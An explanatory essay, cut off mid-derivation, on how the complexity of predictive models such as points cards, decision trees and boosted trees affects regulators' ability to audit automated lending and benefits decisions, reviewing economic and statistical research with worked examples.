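# Model complexity and auditability: how far complicated models limit the oversight of automated decisions

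## What makes a model complex and what an audit of it involves

A predictive model is a rule, usually fitted to past data, that turns facts about a case into a score or a yes/no output. Benefits agencies use such models to pick claims for investigation, banks use them to decide on loans, and insurers and employers use them to sort applicants. Because the results can have serious consequences, laws and supervisors increasingly call for audits, in which someone independent checks whether a model meets some requirement, such as equal treatment of men and women.

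Some of the models are short enough to write on an index card. Others add up thousands of small calculations over hundreds of facts about a person, and people have long worried that no regulator or auditor can properly check a model of that kind. Economists, computer scientists, lawyers and bank supervisors have all studied whether the worry is justified and what to do if it is.

### One score in three versions

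Suppose a benefits agency starts by using a points card to choose which claims to investigate for overpayment. A claimant gets 4 points for an earlier overpayment, 3 for reported income that swings from month to month, 2 for a change of address in the past year and 1 for a late document. Investigators examine any claim that scores 6 points or more.

With four yes/no inputs, the card can distinguish only sixteen kinds of claimant, and an auditor can list them all in a few minutes. Seven of the sixteen reach 6 points. The list also shows two things the agency may not have noticed. An earlier overpayment is never enough by itself to trigger an investigation, and a claimant without one is investigated only if all three of the other facts apply. But the auditor needs data about claimants to learn whether the points match real overpayments, or whether the people who move house often are mostly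 young or foreign, because she cannot learn either from the card alone.

Next the staff fit a decision tree, a sequence of yes/no questions in which each answer determines the next question, until the path ends in a "leaf" that holds the decision. If the tree draws on twenty facts and no path is longer than five questions, it has at most 32 leaves and fits on one sheet of paper. An auditor can trace any claimant's path and read the whole tree. She will find patterns that a points card cannot represent, for instance that a change of address counts against claimants with children but makes no difference to anyone else.

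Trees do not stay readable as they grow. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, pointed out that the size of a tree may increase much faster than the length of a single path through it. At fifteen questions deep, the agency's tree could have 32,768 leaves. A clerk could still trace one claimant's path in a minute or two, but nobody could read the whole tree. An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a trained person can read and follow, and in Lipton's view no type of model is automatically interpretable. A very deep tree, or a linear model with a huge number of weights, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers who want readable trees therefore limit their depth, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does.

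Finally, a contractor supplies a boosted-tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. This one has 300 inputs and 500 trees, each three questions deep. To score a claimant, the software works through 1,500 questions, takes one number from each tree and adds up the 500 numbers. A patient auditor with the file could do this by hand. She could also confirm that nationality is not among the inputs, or change one fact about a claimant and recompute the score. But she could not tell from reading the file how a change of address affects scores in general, because its effect may be spread over dozens of trees and depend in each on the answers to other questions.

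In *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’* (2019), published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, three officials from the Authority and the Bank of England compared linear models and small trees with the boosted trees their teams had fitted to mortgage data to predict arrears. They found the boosted trees more accurate than simple trees and harder to explain.

### Senses of complexity

Model complexity is how many inputs, parameters (the numbers that the fitting process sets) and interactions between inputs it takes to describe a model's behaviour in full. Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. For example, a change of address might matter only for claimants with children.

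Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, proposed a way to measure these things separately, whatever the type of model. They split a model's prediction into three parts:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j) + IA(x)$$

Here $f_0$ is the average prediction, each $f_j$ is a curve that shows the effect of one input by itself, and $IA(x)$ is the remainder, which is due to interactions between inputs. Interaction strength is roughly the share of the variation in the predictions that the curves do not reproduce. It is zero for the score on a points card.

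A model that uses fewer inputs can have stronger interactions between them. Molnar and colleagues fitted models to data on 2,000 superconducting materials with 81 inputs. Their linear model used all 81 inputs and had no interactions. A decision tree only two questions deep used three inputs and had an interaction strength of 0.22, close to the 0.25 of a random forest, which averages many large trees and also used all 81 inputs.

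Interactions also make a full description long. A model with $n$ inputs can have up to $2^n - 1$ components, one for every combination of inputs. That is 15 components for four inputs, about a million for twenty, and a 91-digit number for 300. The agency's boosted trees have far fewer than this maximum, because a tree three questions deep can combine at most three inputs at a time. Even so, 500 such trees can contain up to 2,000 different three-way combinations. Some designs deliberately limit interactions. The explainable boosting machine, for example, allows one curve per input and a few pairwise terms.

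Capacity is a property of a type of model, not of any one fitted model. It is the range of patterns, including arbitrary ones, that the type can fit. Boosted trees can fit odd exceptions for a handful of claimants, but the particular model that the contractor delivered may contain none. Molnar and colleagues found an example of this difference in bicycle rental data, where a random forest had an interaction strength of only 0.06, although random forests often pick up strong interactions. An auditor can find out what a fitted model contains by reading it, but has to allow for everything the type could do if the type is all they know.

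People also call a system complex because it keeps changing. A model that refits itself every night on new claims may be simple on any given day, but an audit describes only the version it tested. Many systems are also pipelines of several models. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give the example of a hiring tool that sorts applicants into job categories, uses a different algorithm for each category to score them between 0 and 1, and then applies a cut-off to produce a recommendation. Even if every stage is readable, an error in the sorting can distort the scores and recommendations that follow.

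Different bodies of evidence address different senses of complexity. Accuracy comparisons and experiments with human readers mostly deal with inputs and interactions in a single, fixed model. The mathematical results on auditing depend largely on capacity. Self-updating models and pipelines mainly concern the agencies and supervisors that deal with systems in use.

### What it means for a model to be auditable

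*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes auditability as the capacity of a system for systematic and independent evaluation against predefined standards, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. This usefully leaves open whether an auditor must understand a model to audit it. But it treats auditability as a feature of the system, when it also depends heavily on who is auditing and what they want to know. A more workable definition is how far an outside reviewer, with given access, skill and budget, can establish whether a system meets a stated requirement.

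The requirement has to be definite. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), which concerns software agents but carries over easily, counts a claim as auditable only when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records the auditor needs and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. "The benefits score is fair" is therefore not auditable, but it could be replaced with "From January to March, version 3 of the score led to investigations of women at a rate no more than one percentage point above that of men, according to the agency's decision log." That claim is auditable whether version 3 is a points card or 500 decision trees.

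Auditors can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can send inputs to the model and see its outputs, but can't see its internals. With white-box access, they can examine the internals, such as parameters and code. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes various levels of "grey-box" access between the two, and adds "outside-the-box" access to material such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car. In this analogy, an auditor who also has the model's parameters can both crash-test the car and inspect every component.

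Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the least an auditor should get, because it produces evidence about the model in use, whereas the same training data or procedure can produce many different models. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Cen and Alur accept that tests from outside cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Neither position settles how much an auditor can learn from white-box access. An auditor who can inspect all 500 of the agency's boosted trees may still be unable to say what the model does in general.

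### Four questions for the same score

*Is the gap in outcomes between groups too large?* A common measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share who receive a given decision. If the agency investigates 6% of women and 4% of men, the gap is two percentage points. The calculation is the same for all three versions of the score. The auditor needs a large enough sample of decisions and the sex of each claimant, but she does not need to examine how the score is computed.

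Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this with simulated audits in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained 1,650 small models on synthetic data. Neural networks of various sizes acted as auditors and estimated the gap in each model's average predictions, using 4 to 100 queries. Some of these networks saw only the model's outputs, while others also saw its internal calculations. More queries and a larger auditing network improved the estimates more than deeper access to the model did. The audited models had only five inputs each, so the experiment is weak evidence about a model with 300 inputs.

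If the law bars the agency from using nationality, an auditor can check whether it appears in the model's list of inputs. An auditor without the list can test the model from outside. Molnar and colleagues do this by taking real cases, changing the value of one input, and checking whether any prediction changes. Repeating the test for each input gives a count of the inputs the model uses. On small decision trees that used one, two or four inputs, this count was off by 0.28 on average with a sample of 10 cases and exactly right with 500.

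A large model is harder to check than the points card, for which sixteen cases are enough. It might use nationality only for self-employed claimants over sixty who have recently moved, and a sample may include nobody like that. A model may also use a stand-in, such as a postcode that carries much the same information as nationality, and to find one the auditor needs data that link the inputs to the forbidden factor. Casper and colleagues warn that a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in how it reaches its outputs. Auditors don't always need to see inside a model to check whether it uses a forbidden factor, but doing so is more useful the more interactions the model has.

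An auditor may ask why the agency flagged a particular person. For the points card or the small tree, the auditor can find the answer in the calculation, if they can see it. For the boosted trees, the calculation is 1,500 questions long, so people turn instead to a post-hoc explanation, a simplified description of a complex model's behaviour made after the model is built. The FCA and Bank of England officials ran an explanation algorithm on their mortgage model to identify the factors behind individual predictions, and cautioned that such tools may offer only indicative insight. They also noted that different audiences need different explanations. A rejected borrower probably wants a short summary and some idea of what to change, while the manager responsible for the model needs to understand much more.

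By querying the model from outside, an auditor can answer a narrower version of the question, such as whether this claimant would have escaped investigation had she not moved house. Casper and colleagues consider black-box methods alone often inadequate for a reliable account of the reasons behind a decision. Of an auditor's questions, this one most clearly calls for access to the model's internals, which the auditor must also be able to understand.

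An auditor can check whether the model in use is the one the agency approved without understanding how it works. The agency stores a digital fingerprint of the approved file, a short code that changes if the file does, and the auditor compares it with the fingerprint of the file in use. Someone must have access to that file, but the check is no harder for a model with 500 trees than for a points card. If the model refits itself every night, its fingerprint will change, so the agency would also have to approve the updating procedure. *FunnelAudit* (2026) notes that cryptographic systems can prove that an agreed audit ran on a particular model without revealing the model.

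An auditor with only black-box access is at a disadvantage because she has to trust that the answers she receives come from the real model. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who sometimes reports the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. Seeing the model's internals was decisive in catching this.

### Three sources of opacity

A model can be opaque to an overseer for reasons other than complexity. The researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adapts to the governance of AI more broadly. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. The second is a lack of the skill needed to read code. The third comes from the way machine-learning models work at scale, and it remains even when an expert has full access to the model. Only this third form raises the question of whether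 complexity itself limits oversight.

Burrell separated these kinds of opacity because they call for different remedies. If a vendor treats the four-input points card as a trade secret, claimants and courts cannot see how it works, even though the model is simple, and the remedy is disclosure. If the agency's inspectors cannot read a decision tree, the remedy is training or recruitment. If the model is too complex to follow, the remedy is a simpler model or new auditing methods.

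In practice these forms of opacity occur together, and people can blame complexity for problems that the others cause. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that much writing on the subject overstates technical opacity, since an owner can disclose a great deal about even the most inscrutable algorithm. They focus on deliberate secrecy, which organisations usually defend by citing trade secrets or the risk that people will game the system. Verma and colleagues list model complexity as one of several obstacles to auditing, alongside poor documentation and a lack of agreed standards. Some of the obstacles they list are shortages of audit capacity, meaning the staff, skill, money, time and legal access that an overseer has for auditing.

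### The argument for limiting complexity

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) named the problem the complexity–oversight trade-off and analysed it using an economic model of a regulator and a lender.

1. Complex models predict better than simple ones.
2. Overseers cannot fully inspect complex models.
3. Organisations that use models without effective checks will follow their own interests where these differ from the public's.
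4. Therefore society must either limit the complexity of models, and give up some accuracy, or change the way it oversees them.

The argument depends on premise 1, because without it an agency could simply use the points card. Blattner and colleagues use a logit model with ten variables, a close relative of the points card, as their example of a model simple enough to be fully transparent, and they assume that choosing it reduces predictive performance. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, the economist Diane Coyle likewise writes that larger models generally perform better and are harder to understand, and concludes that holding them to account will almost always mean monitoring their results afterwards. Testing the premise requires comparing simple and complex models on the same data, including how large the difference in performance is and whether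 it changes any decisions.

Blattner and colleagues give several reasons for the second premise. An overseer may lack resources or expertise, the law may limit what it can demand, or the model may be so complex that even its builders struggle to describe it. Only the last reason concerns complexity. Mathematical proofs about how many queries an audit requires can isolate the effect of complexity, and so can experiments in which people can see the whole model. Studies of working auditors show which of these obstacles they face in practice.

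The worry behind premise 3 is that a lender might build a model that under-predicts default to take on more risk than its regulator would accept, or that a hiring agency's model might under-predict the performance of minority applicants. Cofone and Strandburg argue more generally that decision-makers in government and business are imperfect agents of the public and can use secrecy to hide this. Economic theory can show how much damage such conflicts of interest would do under different rules, but evidence from deployed systems is needed to establish whether organisations behave this way.

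The evidence on the choice this conclusion offers is more practical. It covers what happened when agencies chose one kind of model over another, what courts and legislatures have required, and how bank and insurance supervisors decide which models to approve.

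## An economic model of when regulators should allow complex models

Blattner and colleagues use a game between a lender and a regulator to examine the case for simple models. The lender builds a credit score and the regulator oversees it, but they partly disagree about what makes a good score, and the lender's model is too complex for the regulator to read in full. The regulator can either require a model simple enough to read in full, or allow any model and set limits on a short summary of it. The same game could describe a company and its hiring manager, or a hospital and the firm that sells it a screening tool.

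### How the game works

The lender wants the score to predict repayment with the lowest possible squared error, averaged over all borrowers. The error is the difference between a borrower's predicted chance of repaying and what happened (1 for repayment, 0 for default). The lender's ideal model, $f_L$, therefore gives each applicant the true chance of repayment for someone with their credit file. The regulator has a different ideal model, $f_R$, because she may want smaller differences between ethnic groups, or more caution about people who would default in a recession. Her loss is the average squared distance between the score in use and $f_R$.

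The regulator sees only a linear summary of the lender's model. To produce it, someone runs a regression of the model's scores on a few facts about applicants, perhaps five, and gives her the coefficients. Many different models have the same summary, and she cannot tell them apart. The game then has two moves:

1. The regulator decides what coefficients the summary must have.
2. The lender picks its favourite among all the models, simple or complex, whose summary has those coefficients.

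Blattner and colleagues prove that the resulting score has two parts:

$$\hat f(x) = x_S'\beta_R + r_L(x)$$

The first part is a weighted sum of the summary variables $x_S$, and the regulator sets the weights $\beta_R$. The second part, $r_L(x)$, is the lender's ideal model minus that model's own weighted sum of those variables. It contains the effects of all the other inputs and all the interactions.

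The lender can't use this remainder to undo the regulator's choice, because anything in the remainder that was correlated with the summary variables would change the coefficients. Since the remainder must be uncorrelated with those variables, the squared error splits into two separate sums, one for each part of the score, so the lender's best remainder is the same whatever weights the regulator sets.

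If the regulator instead insists on a simple model, there is no remainder. She dictates every weight, but the score uses only a few variables from the credit file.

### When the regulator does better with complex models

Under either policy, the regulator falls short of her ideal. If she allows complex models, she loses the part of the disagreement that the summary fails to capture. If she insists on simple ones, she loses the part of her own ideal model that a few variables cannot reproduce. Theorem 1 compares the two losses. She should allow complex models if and only if

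$$\min_{\beta}\, E\big[(f_L(x)-f_R(x)-x_S'\beta)^2\big] \;<\; \min_{\beta}\, E\big[(f_R(x)-x_T'\beta)^2\big]$$

where $S$ is the set of variables in the summary, $T$ is the set of variables in the simple model, and $E$ is an average over applicants. In words, complex models are better for her when the disagreement is easier to summarise than her own ideal model.

If the lender gives far too much weight to one variable, and that variable is in the summary, the regulator can correct it. She has more trouble with a disagreement spread over hundreds of interactions, even if each is small. A large disagreement therefore does not by itself favour simple models. Blattner and colleagues conclude that simplicity rules are a bad choice for the regulator unless the disagreement is about as large and as complicated as her ideal model. That follows from the inequality, but theory alone can't establish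 how often real disagreements are that large.

The theorem also covers a case in which simplicity causes the disagreement. Suppose a vendor trains a medical test on one group of patients and a hospital treats a different group. Both want the true risk for each patient. A sufficiently flexible model gives the right answer for every type of patient, so it does not matter which group the vendor trained it on. A simple model must misestimate the risk for some patients, and the vendor and the hospital will disagree about which errors matter most. The result requires that the vendor's data include every type of patient the hospital treats, and it does not account for the difficulty of fitting a flexible model to limited data.

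### A worked example

Blattner and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a score that depends on only two yes/no facts. In the lending version, $x_1$ records whether the applicant has defaulted before, and $x_2$ whether they have a home-equity credit line, which lets them borrow against their house. Half of applicants have defaulted before, a share $q = 0.3$ have a credit line, and the two facts are unrelated. Every possible model then has the form

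$$f(x) = \theta_0 + (x_1 - 0.5)\,\theta_1 + (x_2 - 0.3)\,\theta_2 + (x_1 - 0.5)(x_2 - 0.3)\,\theta_{12}$$

The summary includes only $x_1$, so the regulator controls $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$, and the lender controls $\theta_2$ and $\theta_{12}$.

Blattner and colleagues leave the effects as symbols, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the lender wants a credit line to have an effect of 0.4 and the regulator wants 0.3, but they agree on everything else, including an interaction of 0.2. If the regulator allows the complex model, its scores are 0.07 above her ideal for the 30% of applicants with a credit line and 0.03 below it for the other 70%. Her loss is $0.3 \times 0.07^2 + 0.7 \times 0.03^2 = 0.0021$.

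If she insists on a simple model that uses only $x_1$, it omits the whole effect of the credit line and the interaction. The variance of $x_2$ is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$ and that of the interaction term is $0.25 \times 0.21 = 0.0525$, so her loss is $0.3^2 \times 0.21 + 0.2^2 \times 0.0525 = 0.021$. This is ten times her loss with the complex model.

Now suppose the regulator worries about a recession, in which people who have borrowed against their houses often default. She wants a credit line to count slightly against an applicant, with an effect of −0.1. Her loss is now $0.5^2 \times 0.21 = 0.0525$ under the complex model and $0.1^2 \times 0.21 + 0.0021 = 0.0042$ under the simple model, so she prefers the simple model.

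| Effect the regulator wants for $x_2$ | Her loss: complex model, summary on $x_1$ | Her loss: simple model on $x_1$ | Her loss: complex model, summary on $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0021 | 0.0210 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.0525 | 0.0042 | 0 |

The two policies are equally good when the regulator wants an effect of about 0.19. The regulator can therefore prefer a simple model even if both sides think a credit line is a good sign. If it wants an effect of 0.15, for example, it would rather ignore credit lines than let the lender count them at 0.4.

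In the last column of the table, the summary includes $x_2$ instead of $x_1$. The regulator now sets the effect of the credit line herself. The lender sets everything else, but they agree on that, so her loss is zero in both cases.

### General and targeted explainers

The choice of summary therefore matters as much as the choice between simple and complex models. Such a summary is a post-hoc explanation, usually designed to reproduce as much of the model's overall behaviour as possible. Blattner and colleagues call an explainer with this aim "agnostic", but "general explainer" is plainer. If the two facts in the example are equally important on average, a general explainer will pick $x_1$, because previous defaults vary more between applicants than credit lines do (a variance of 0.25 against 0.21). This gives the regulator the better overall picture of the model but leaves out credit lines,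 the only thing in dispute.

Theorem 2 gives the best choice of summary variables:

$$S^* = \arg\min_{S}\; E_\eta\, \min_{\beta}\, E\big[(f_L(x)-f_R(x)-x_S'\beta)^2\big]$$

Here $E_\eta$ is an average over the situations the regulator thinks possible when she sets the policy. A general explainer minimises the same expression with $f_L$ alone in place of $f_L - f_R$. The optimal explainer is a targeted one, which summarises the part of the model where the regulator and the lender disagree.

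For a regulator who wants smaller differences between groups, the targeted explainer has a simple form. Suppose she subtracts from the lender's accuracy a penalty of $\lambda$ times the difference in average score between the majority and the minority. Her ideal model is then

$$f_R(x) = f_L(x) - \frac{\lambda}{2\bar g(1-\bar g)}\,\big(g(x)-\bar g\big)$$

where $g(x)$ is the chance that someone with credit file $x$ belongs to the majority, and $\bar g$ is the majority's share of all applicants. She wants lower scores for people whose files look typical of the majority and higher scores for people whose files look typical of the minority. The best variables for her summary are therefore the ones that predict group membership, which may not be the ones that predict repayment.

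### The test on credit files

Blattner and colleagues tested both policies on about 300,000 American credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. Each file had 518 variables, and the models predicted whether the cardholder would default within 24 months. The researchers inferred ethnicity from names and addresses, and classed about a fifth of the sample as minority. The complex model used boosted trees. The simple model was a linear regression on five variables, and each explainer also used five. The researchers fitted everything on 80% of the files and measured the results on the rest. In most cases, they assumed that the lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85%.

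The table gives the results from the July 2023 version for a regulator concerned about ethnic differences. The approval gap is the majority's approval rate minus the minority's.

| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Gap in average score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's boosted trees, no limits | 4.55 | 0.1013 | 0.0934 |
| Lender's five-variable regression | 1.79 | 0.0620 | 0.1103 |
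| Lender's boosted trees, general explainer | 0.87 | 0.0456 | 0.1025 |
| Lender's boosted trees, targeted explainer | 0.04 | 0.0398 | 0.1031 |
| Regulator's five-variable regression | 1.00 | 0.0348 | 0.1142 |
| Regulator's boosted trees | −2.33 | 0.0092 | 0.1077 |

With no limits, the complex model is the most accurate and has by far the largest approval gap. With the targeted explainer, the gap almost disappears, and the model is still more accurate than either simple one. The general explainer achieves most of that reduction and is slightly better for the lender, although the paper's introduction says the targeted explainer gives the best outcomes for both sides.

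The general explainer selected signs of past trouble, such as the percentage of a person's accounts that had ever been delinquent. The targeted explainer's variables included a person's average credit limit and whether they had recently been a "transactor", someone who pays off the card each month. Blattner and colleagues suggest that these latter variables reflect access to credit more than risk, which may be why they reveal so much about differences between groups.

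In the paper's results table, the regulator's simple model reduces the approval gap by about 3.5 percentage points compared with the lender's unrestricted model. The introduction gives the reduction from a very simple model as only 1.0 points, but in the table that is the gap that remains under the regulator's simple model.

How much accuracy is lost by using a simple model also depends on which simple model one chooses. Giving every cardholder the same average chance of repaying would produce a squared error of about 0.130. The boosted trees reduce this by 28% and the five-variable regression by 15%. But in an appendix, Blattner and colleagues report an error of 0.0959 for an ordinary linear model on all 518 variables, a reduction of 26%. About 85% of the difference between the boosted trees and the five-variable regression therefore comes from discarding 513 variables, and the rest from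 giving up interactions and curved effects. Even a regression on a commercial credit score alone does better than the one on the five chosen variables, with an error of 0.1031.

Nobody could take in a 518-variable linear model at a glance, but an auditor can look up the effect of each input as a single number. The credit test is good evidence against very short models. It is weaker evidence on whether lenders need models with interactions, because it doesn't include approval gaps for models between the two extremes. Blattner and colleagues did repeat the exercise with ten and twenty variables and found the same overall pattern.

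### Do both sides gain?

Blattner and colleagues call the gain from complex models a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one side better off and neither worse off. The ethnic-differences test supports this. The lender cares only about accuracy, and its error is lower with the targeted explainer (0.1031) than with its own simple model (0.1103) or the regulator's (0.1142). The regulator's simple model has a slightly smaller gap in average scores, but she would prefer it only if she gave that gap a weight above 2.2 relative to squared error, and the other figures imply that her weight is roughly 0.3.

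In the second test, the regulator cares only about errors in a bad economy, while the lender gives a good economy a weight of 80% and a bad one 20%. The researchers added 50,000 people whose credit card applications had recently failed, and assumed that all of them would default in a bad economy and none in a good one. The last column below applies the lender's weights to the paper's results.

| Model | Error in good state | Error in bad state | Lender's weighted error |
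|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's boosted trees, no limits | 0.0932 | 0.1778 | 0.110 |
| Lender's five-variable regression | 0.1044 | 0.1959 | 0.123 |
| Lender's boosted trees, general explainer | 0.1231 | 0.1564 | 0.130 |
| Lender's boosted trees, targeted explainer | 0.1246 | 0.1555 | 0.131 |
| Regulator's five-variable regression | 0.1333 | 0.1752 | 0.142 |

The regulator gains from the complex model with an explainer. Whether the lender gains depends on what a simplicity rule involves. If the regulator dictates the weights of the simple model, as in the theorem, the lender's error is 0.142, and moving to the complex model with a targeted explainer would lower it to 0.131. If the rule only requires a simple model and lets the lender fit it, the lender's error is 0.123, so the same move would raise its error. Blattner and colleagues write that both sides prefer the constrained complex models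 to any simple model that a mixture of their preferences would select, but their own figures contradict this for the lender's simple model.

In the abstract of the May 2024 version, Blattner and colleagues still describe a Pareto improvement across their applications. On the 2023 figures, that description is true without qualification only in the ethnic-differences test. A lender that is free to fit its own simple model may therefore have good reason to oppose a switch to complex models with targeted checks.

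The choice of explainer hardly mattered in the recession test. The regulator's error was 0.1564 with the general explainer and 0.1555 with the targeted one. The difference is probably small because past credit trouble predicts both ordinary defaults and the defaults that concern her. The bad state is an assumption about 50,000 people rather than a record of a recession, so the test is better evidence of how the method works than of how much it would protect a bank.

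### What the regulator has to know and do

The regulator in this game can read only a few coefficients, but when Blattner and colleagues solve the game, they assume she knows the distribution of the data, meaning how applicants' characteristics relate to repayment. In the credit test, she works out the coefficients she wants by fitting her own boosted trees to the same files as the lender and summarising the result. Real supervisors who could do this would already have the lender's data and considerable technical skill. They would lack the ability to read a complex model, which may not be the main constraint on most supervisors.

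The theorem applies whatever the reason for the regulator's limited view, so it would apply equally to a simple points card that was kept secret. It therefore establishes what a regulator should do if something limits her to a summary, but not that complexity is what obstructs oversight.

The regulator also has to know where her interests and the lender's diverge. In the two-variable example, a regulator who summarises the wrong variable can lose 0.0525, more than twelve times as much as with a simple model. If she dictates a simple model, she only needs to know what she wants. A regulator who suspects a conflict of interest but can't locate it can therefore protect herself by requiring a simple model.

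Enforcing the coefficients looks easier. The regulator can calculate them from the model's scores for a sample of applicants, so black-box access is enough if the scores come from the model in use. But the coefficients constrain average scores, and many lenders care about approvals. Two applicants who both score 0.80 have the same average as two who score 0.90 and 0.70, yet with a cut-off of 0.85 the lender rejects the first pair and approves one of the second. A lender that wanted more approvals of a certain kind could exploit this. Blattner and colleagues expect similar results when the players care about yes/no decisions, but they prove the theorem only for squared error, and the lender in their credit test does not try to get around the rule.

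The game also leaves out the resources that oversight requires. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), two of whom helped design the game, distinguish rules that apply before a firm trains a model, such as a ban on certain inputs, from rules that apply to the trained model before use and rules that apply to its results. They favour testing the trained model in many cases, because it can prevent harm and because judging a lender by its results may punish bad luck. But a regulator might need the training data and a detailed evaluation to carry out such tests, whereas checking that a model belongs to a fixed set of simple ones may take little effort. This is an argument for simplicity when an agency has few staff.

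Firms may also respond in ways that nobody has modelled. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study of how fair-lending programmes work in practice, concludes that regulators find it very hard to foresee how firms will react to a rule and what organisational problems they will face in complying. It also notes that fair-lending supervision is deliberately confidential, which makes it hard to learn from decades of experience.

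### Simplicity and disadvantaged groups

In *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan went further in defending complexity. They studied scores that rank people for a limited number of places, and counted a score as simple if it puts people with different true prospects into the same category. They assumed that members of a disadvantaged group have less favourable characteristics on average, but that group membership predicts nothing once all the other facts are known. Under these conditions, they proved that every simple score has a more complex alternative that is both more efficient and more equitable.

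They also proved that simplification creates a reason to discriminate. Suppose that applicants with a steady income have a 90% chance of repaying and others have a 50% chance, whatever their group. In the majority, 80% have a steady income, and in the minority, 40% do. A lender who knows whether an applicant has a steady income learns nothing more about their chance of repaying from their group. If a simple score leaves out this information, the average chance of repaying is 82% for the majority and 66% for the minority, so group membership becomes a useful predictor. A lender who uses it will penalise minority applicants who have a steady income.

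These proofs show that a better complex model exists, but a lender might not choose it. In the credit test, the approval gap rose from 1.79 points to 4.55 when the lender moved from its own simple model to boosted trees without limits. It fell to 0.04 only when the regulator imposed a targeted explainer. Together, the two pieces of work suggest that complex models make fairer and more accurate scores possible, but that someone has to require lenders to produce them.

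### Firms that choose to be opaque

In the game between regulator and lender, firms use complex models because these predict better. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, let a firm decide how explainable to make its algorithm. Explainability helps the firm find and fix its own violations, but may also help an auditor to catch them. The firm chooses its level of explainability $e$ and its probability of compliance $p$ to minimise

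$$C(e) + \Psi(e,p) + (1-p)\,m\,\eta(e)\,F$$

$C(e)$ is the cost of making the algorithm more or less explainable than it would naturally be, and $\Psi(e,p)$ is the cost of compliance, which falls as explainability rises. The last term is the expected fine, which is the product of the chance of a violation, the frequency of audits $m$, the chance $\eta(e)$ that an audit detects the violation, and the fine $F$.

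Suppose a firm has a 20% chance of a violation and a 50% chance of an audit, and would pay a $10 million fine if caught. If a more readable model raises an auditor's chance of detecting the violation from 30% to 80%, the expected fine rises by $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 0.5$ million dollars, or $500,000. Holding the other quantities fixed, the firm will adopt the readable model only if its savings on compliance, minus the cost of switching, exceed $500,000.

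Lambin and Raizonville find that audits always encourage explainability if explainability does not affect an auditor's chance of success. If it has a large effect, firms may deliberately make their algorithms more obscure, and audits do more harm than good. Requiring firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are can make matters worse, because the regulator may then concentrate on the firms that are easiest to audit. In such cases, Lambin and Raizonville recommend considering a minimum standard of explainability, or no audits at all. *From Black Box to Glass Box* (2025), the published version, repeats the warning that audits may lead to more black-box algorithms.

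These results are theoretical and use no data on real firms. They rest on the assumptions that the best-performing algorithms are often the least explainable and that the regulator bears the burden of proof. Lambin and Raizonville acknowledge that firms would have much stronger reasons to make their algorithms explainable if they had to prove their innocence.

Their analysis adds an argument for targeted explainers. An auditor calculates the summary from the model's scores, in the same way for a points card as for boosted trees, so a firm gains little protection from this kind of audit by making its model opaque. If the auditor relies on reading code instead, the firm has more reason to write code that is hard to read.

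### Using errors to decide what to disclose

Cofone and Strandburg start from the same conflict of interest, but treat the public as the overseer and ask what decision-makers should have to disclose. They argue that trade secrecy, technical opacity and the risk of gaming justify far less secrecy than organisations claim.

Gaming is a serious risk only if the score imperfectly measures what it is meant to and people can easily change the relevant facts without becoming more deserving. A benefits claimant who learns that an earlier overpayment counts for 4 points cannot do anything about it. If a model is too complex for anyone to understand, people can't game it either, so an organisation that cites complexity as an excuse weakens the excuse of gaming, and vice versa. Trade secrecy is supposed to reward innovation, but an agency that commissions a custom model has already paid the developer.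 Technical opacity results from the decision-maker's choice of algorithm, and a more explainable one is often only slightly less accurate.

Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with error profiles, their term for the pattern of wrong decisions by type and by group. If a benefits score catches nearly every overpayment but also leads to investigations of thousands of innocent people, the agency may be putting its own savings ahead of claimants' interests. Large differences between groups, or between the two types of error, would create a presumption of further disclosure, which the organisation could rebut by explaining the pattern. Disclosure could also vary by audience, so that the public sees error rates but only regulators see the code.

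Such a system could help with the regulator's main difficulty in the lending game, since a lopsided pattern of errors suggests where interests diverge and what a targeted explainer should cover. But many errors go undetected. A lender doesn't learn whether the people it turned down would have repaid, and a benefits agency discovers few overpayments among claimants it never investigates. Blattner and colleagues had no repayment records for their 50,000 unsuccessful card applicants, so they had to assume when those people would default.

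## Mathematical results on how complexity makes audits harder

An auditor usually estimates a model's error rates, its demographic parity gap or the coefficients of an explainer from a sample of its decisions. Computer scientists have calculated how large that sample must be, and the size does not depend on the model's complexity if the model stays the same and the auditor gets truthful answers. Complexity matters when an organisation can change its model after the audit, or when the auditor asks for exact answers about individual decisions.

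### A fixed model and truthful answers

Suppose the auditor wants to know the parity gap in the benefits agency's investigations. She picks $n$ women and $n$ men at random, submits their details and records the share of each group that the model flags. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a share in a random sample, $\hat p$, is far from the true share, $p$:

$$P(|\hat p - p| \ge t) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

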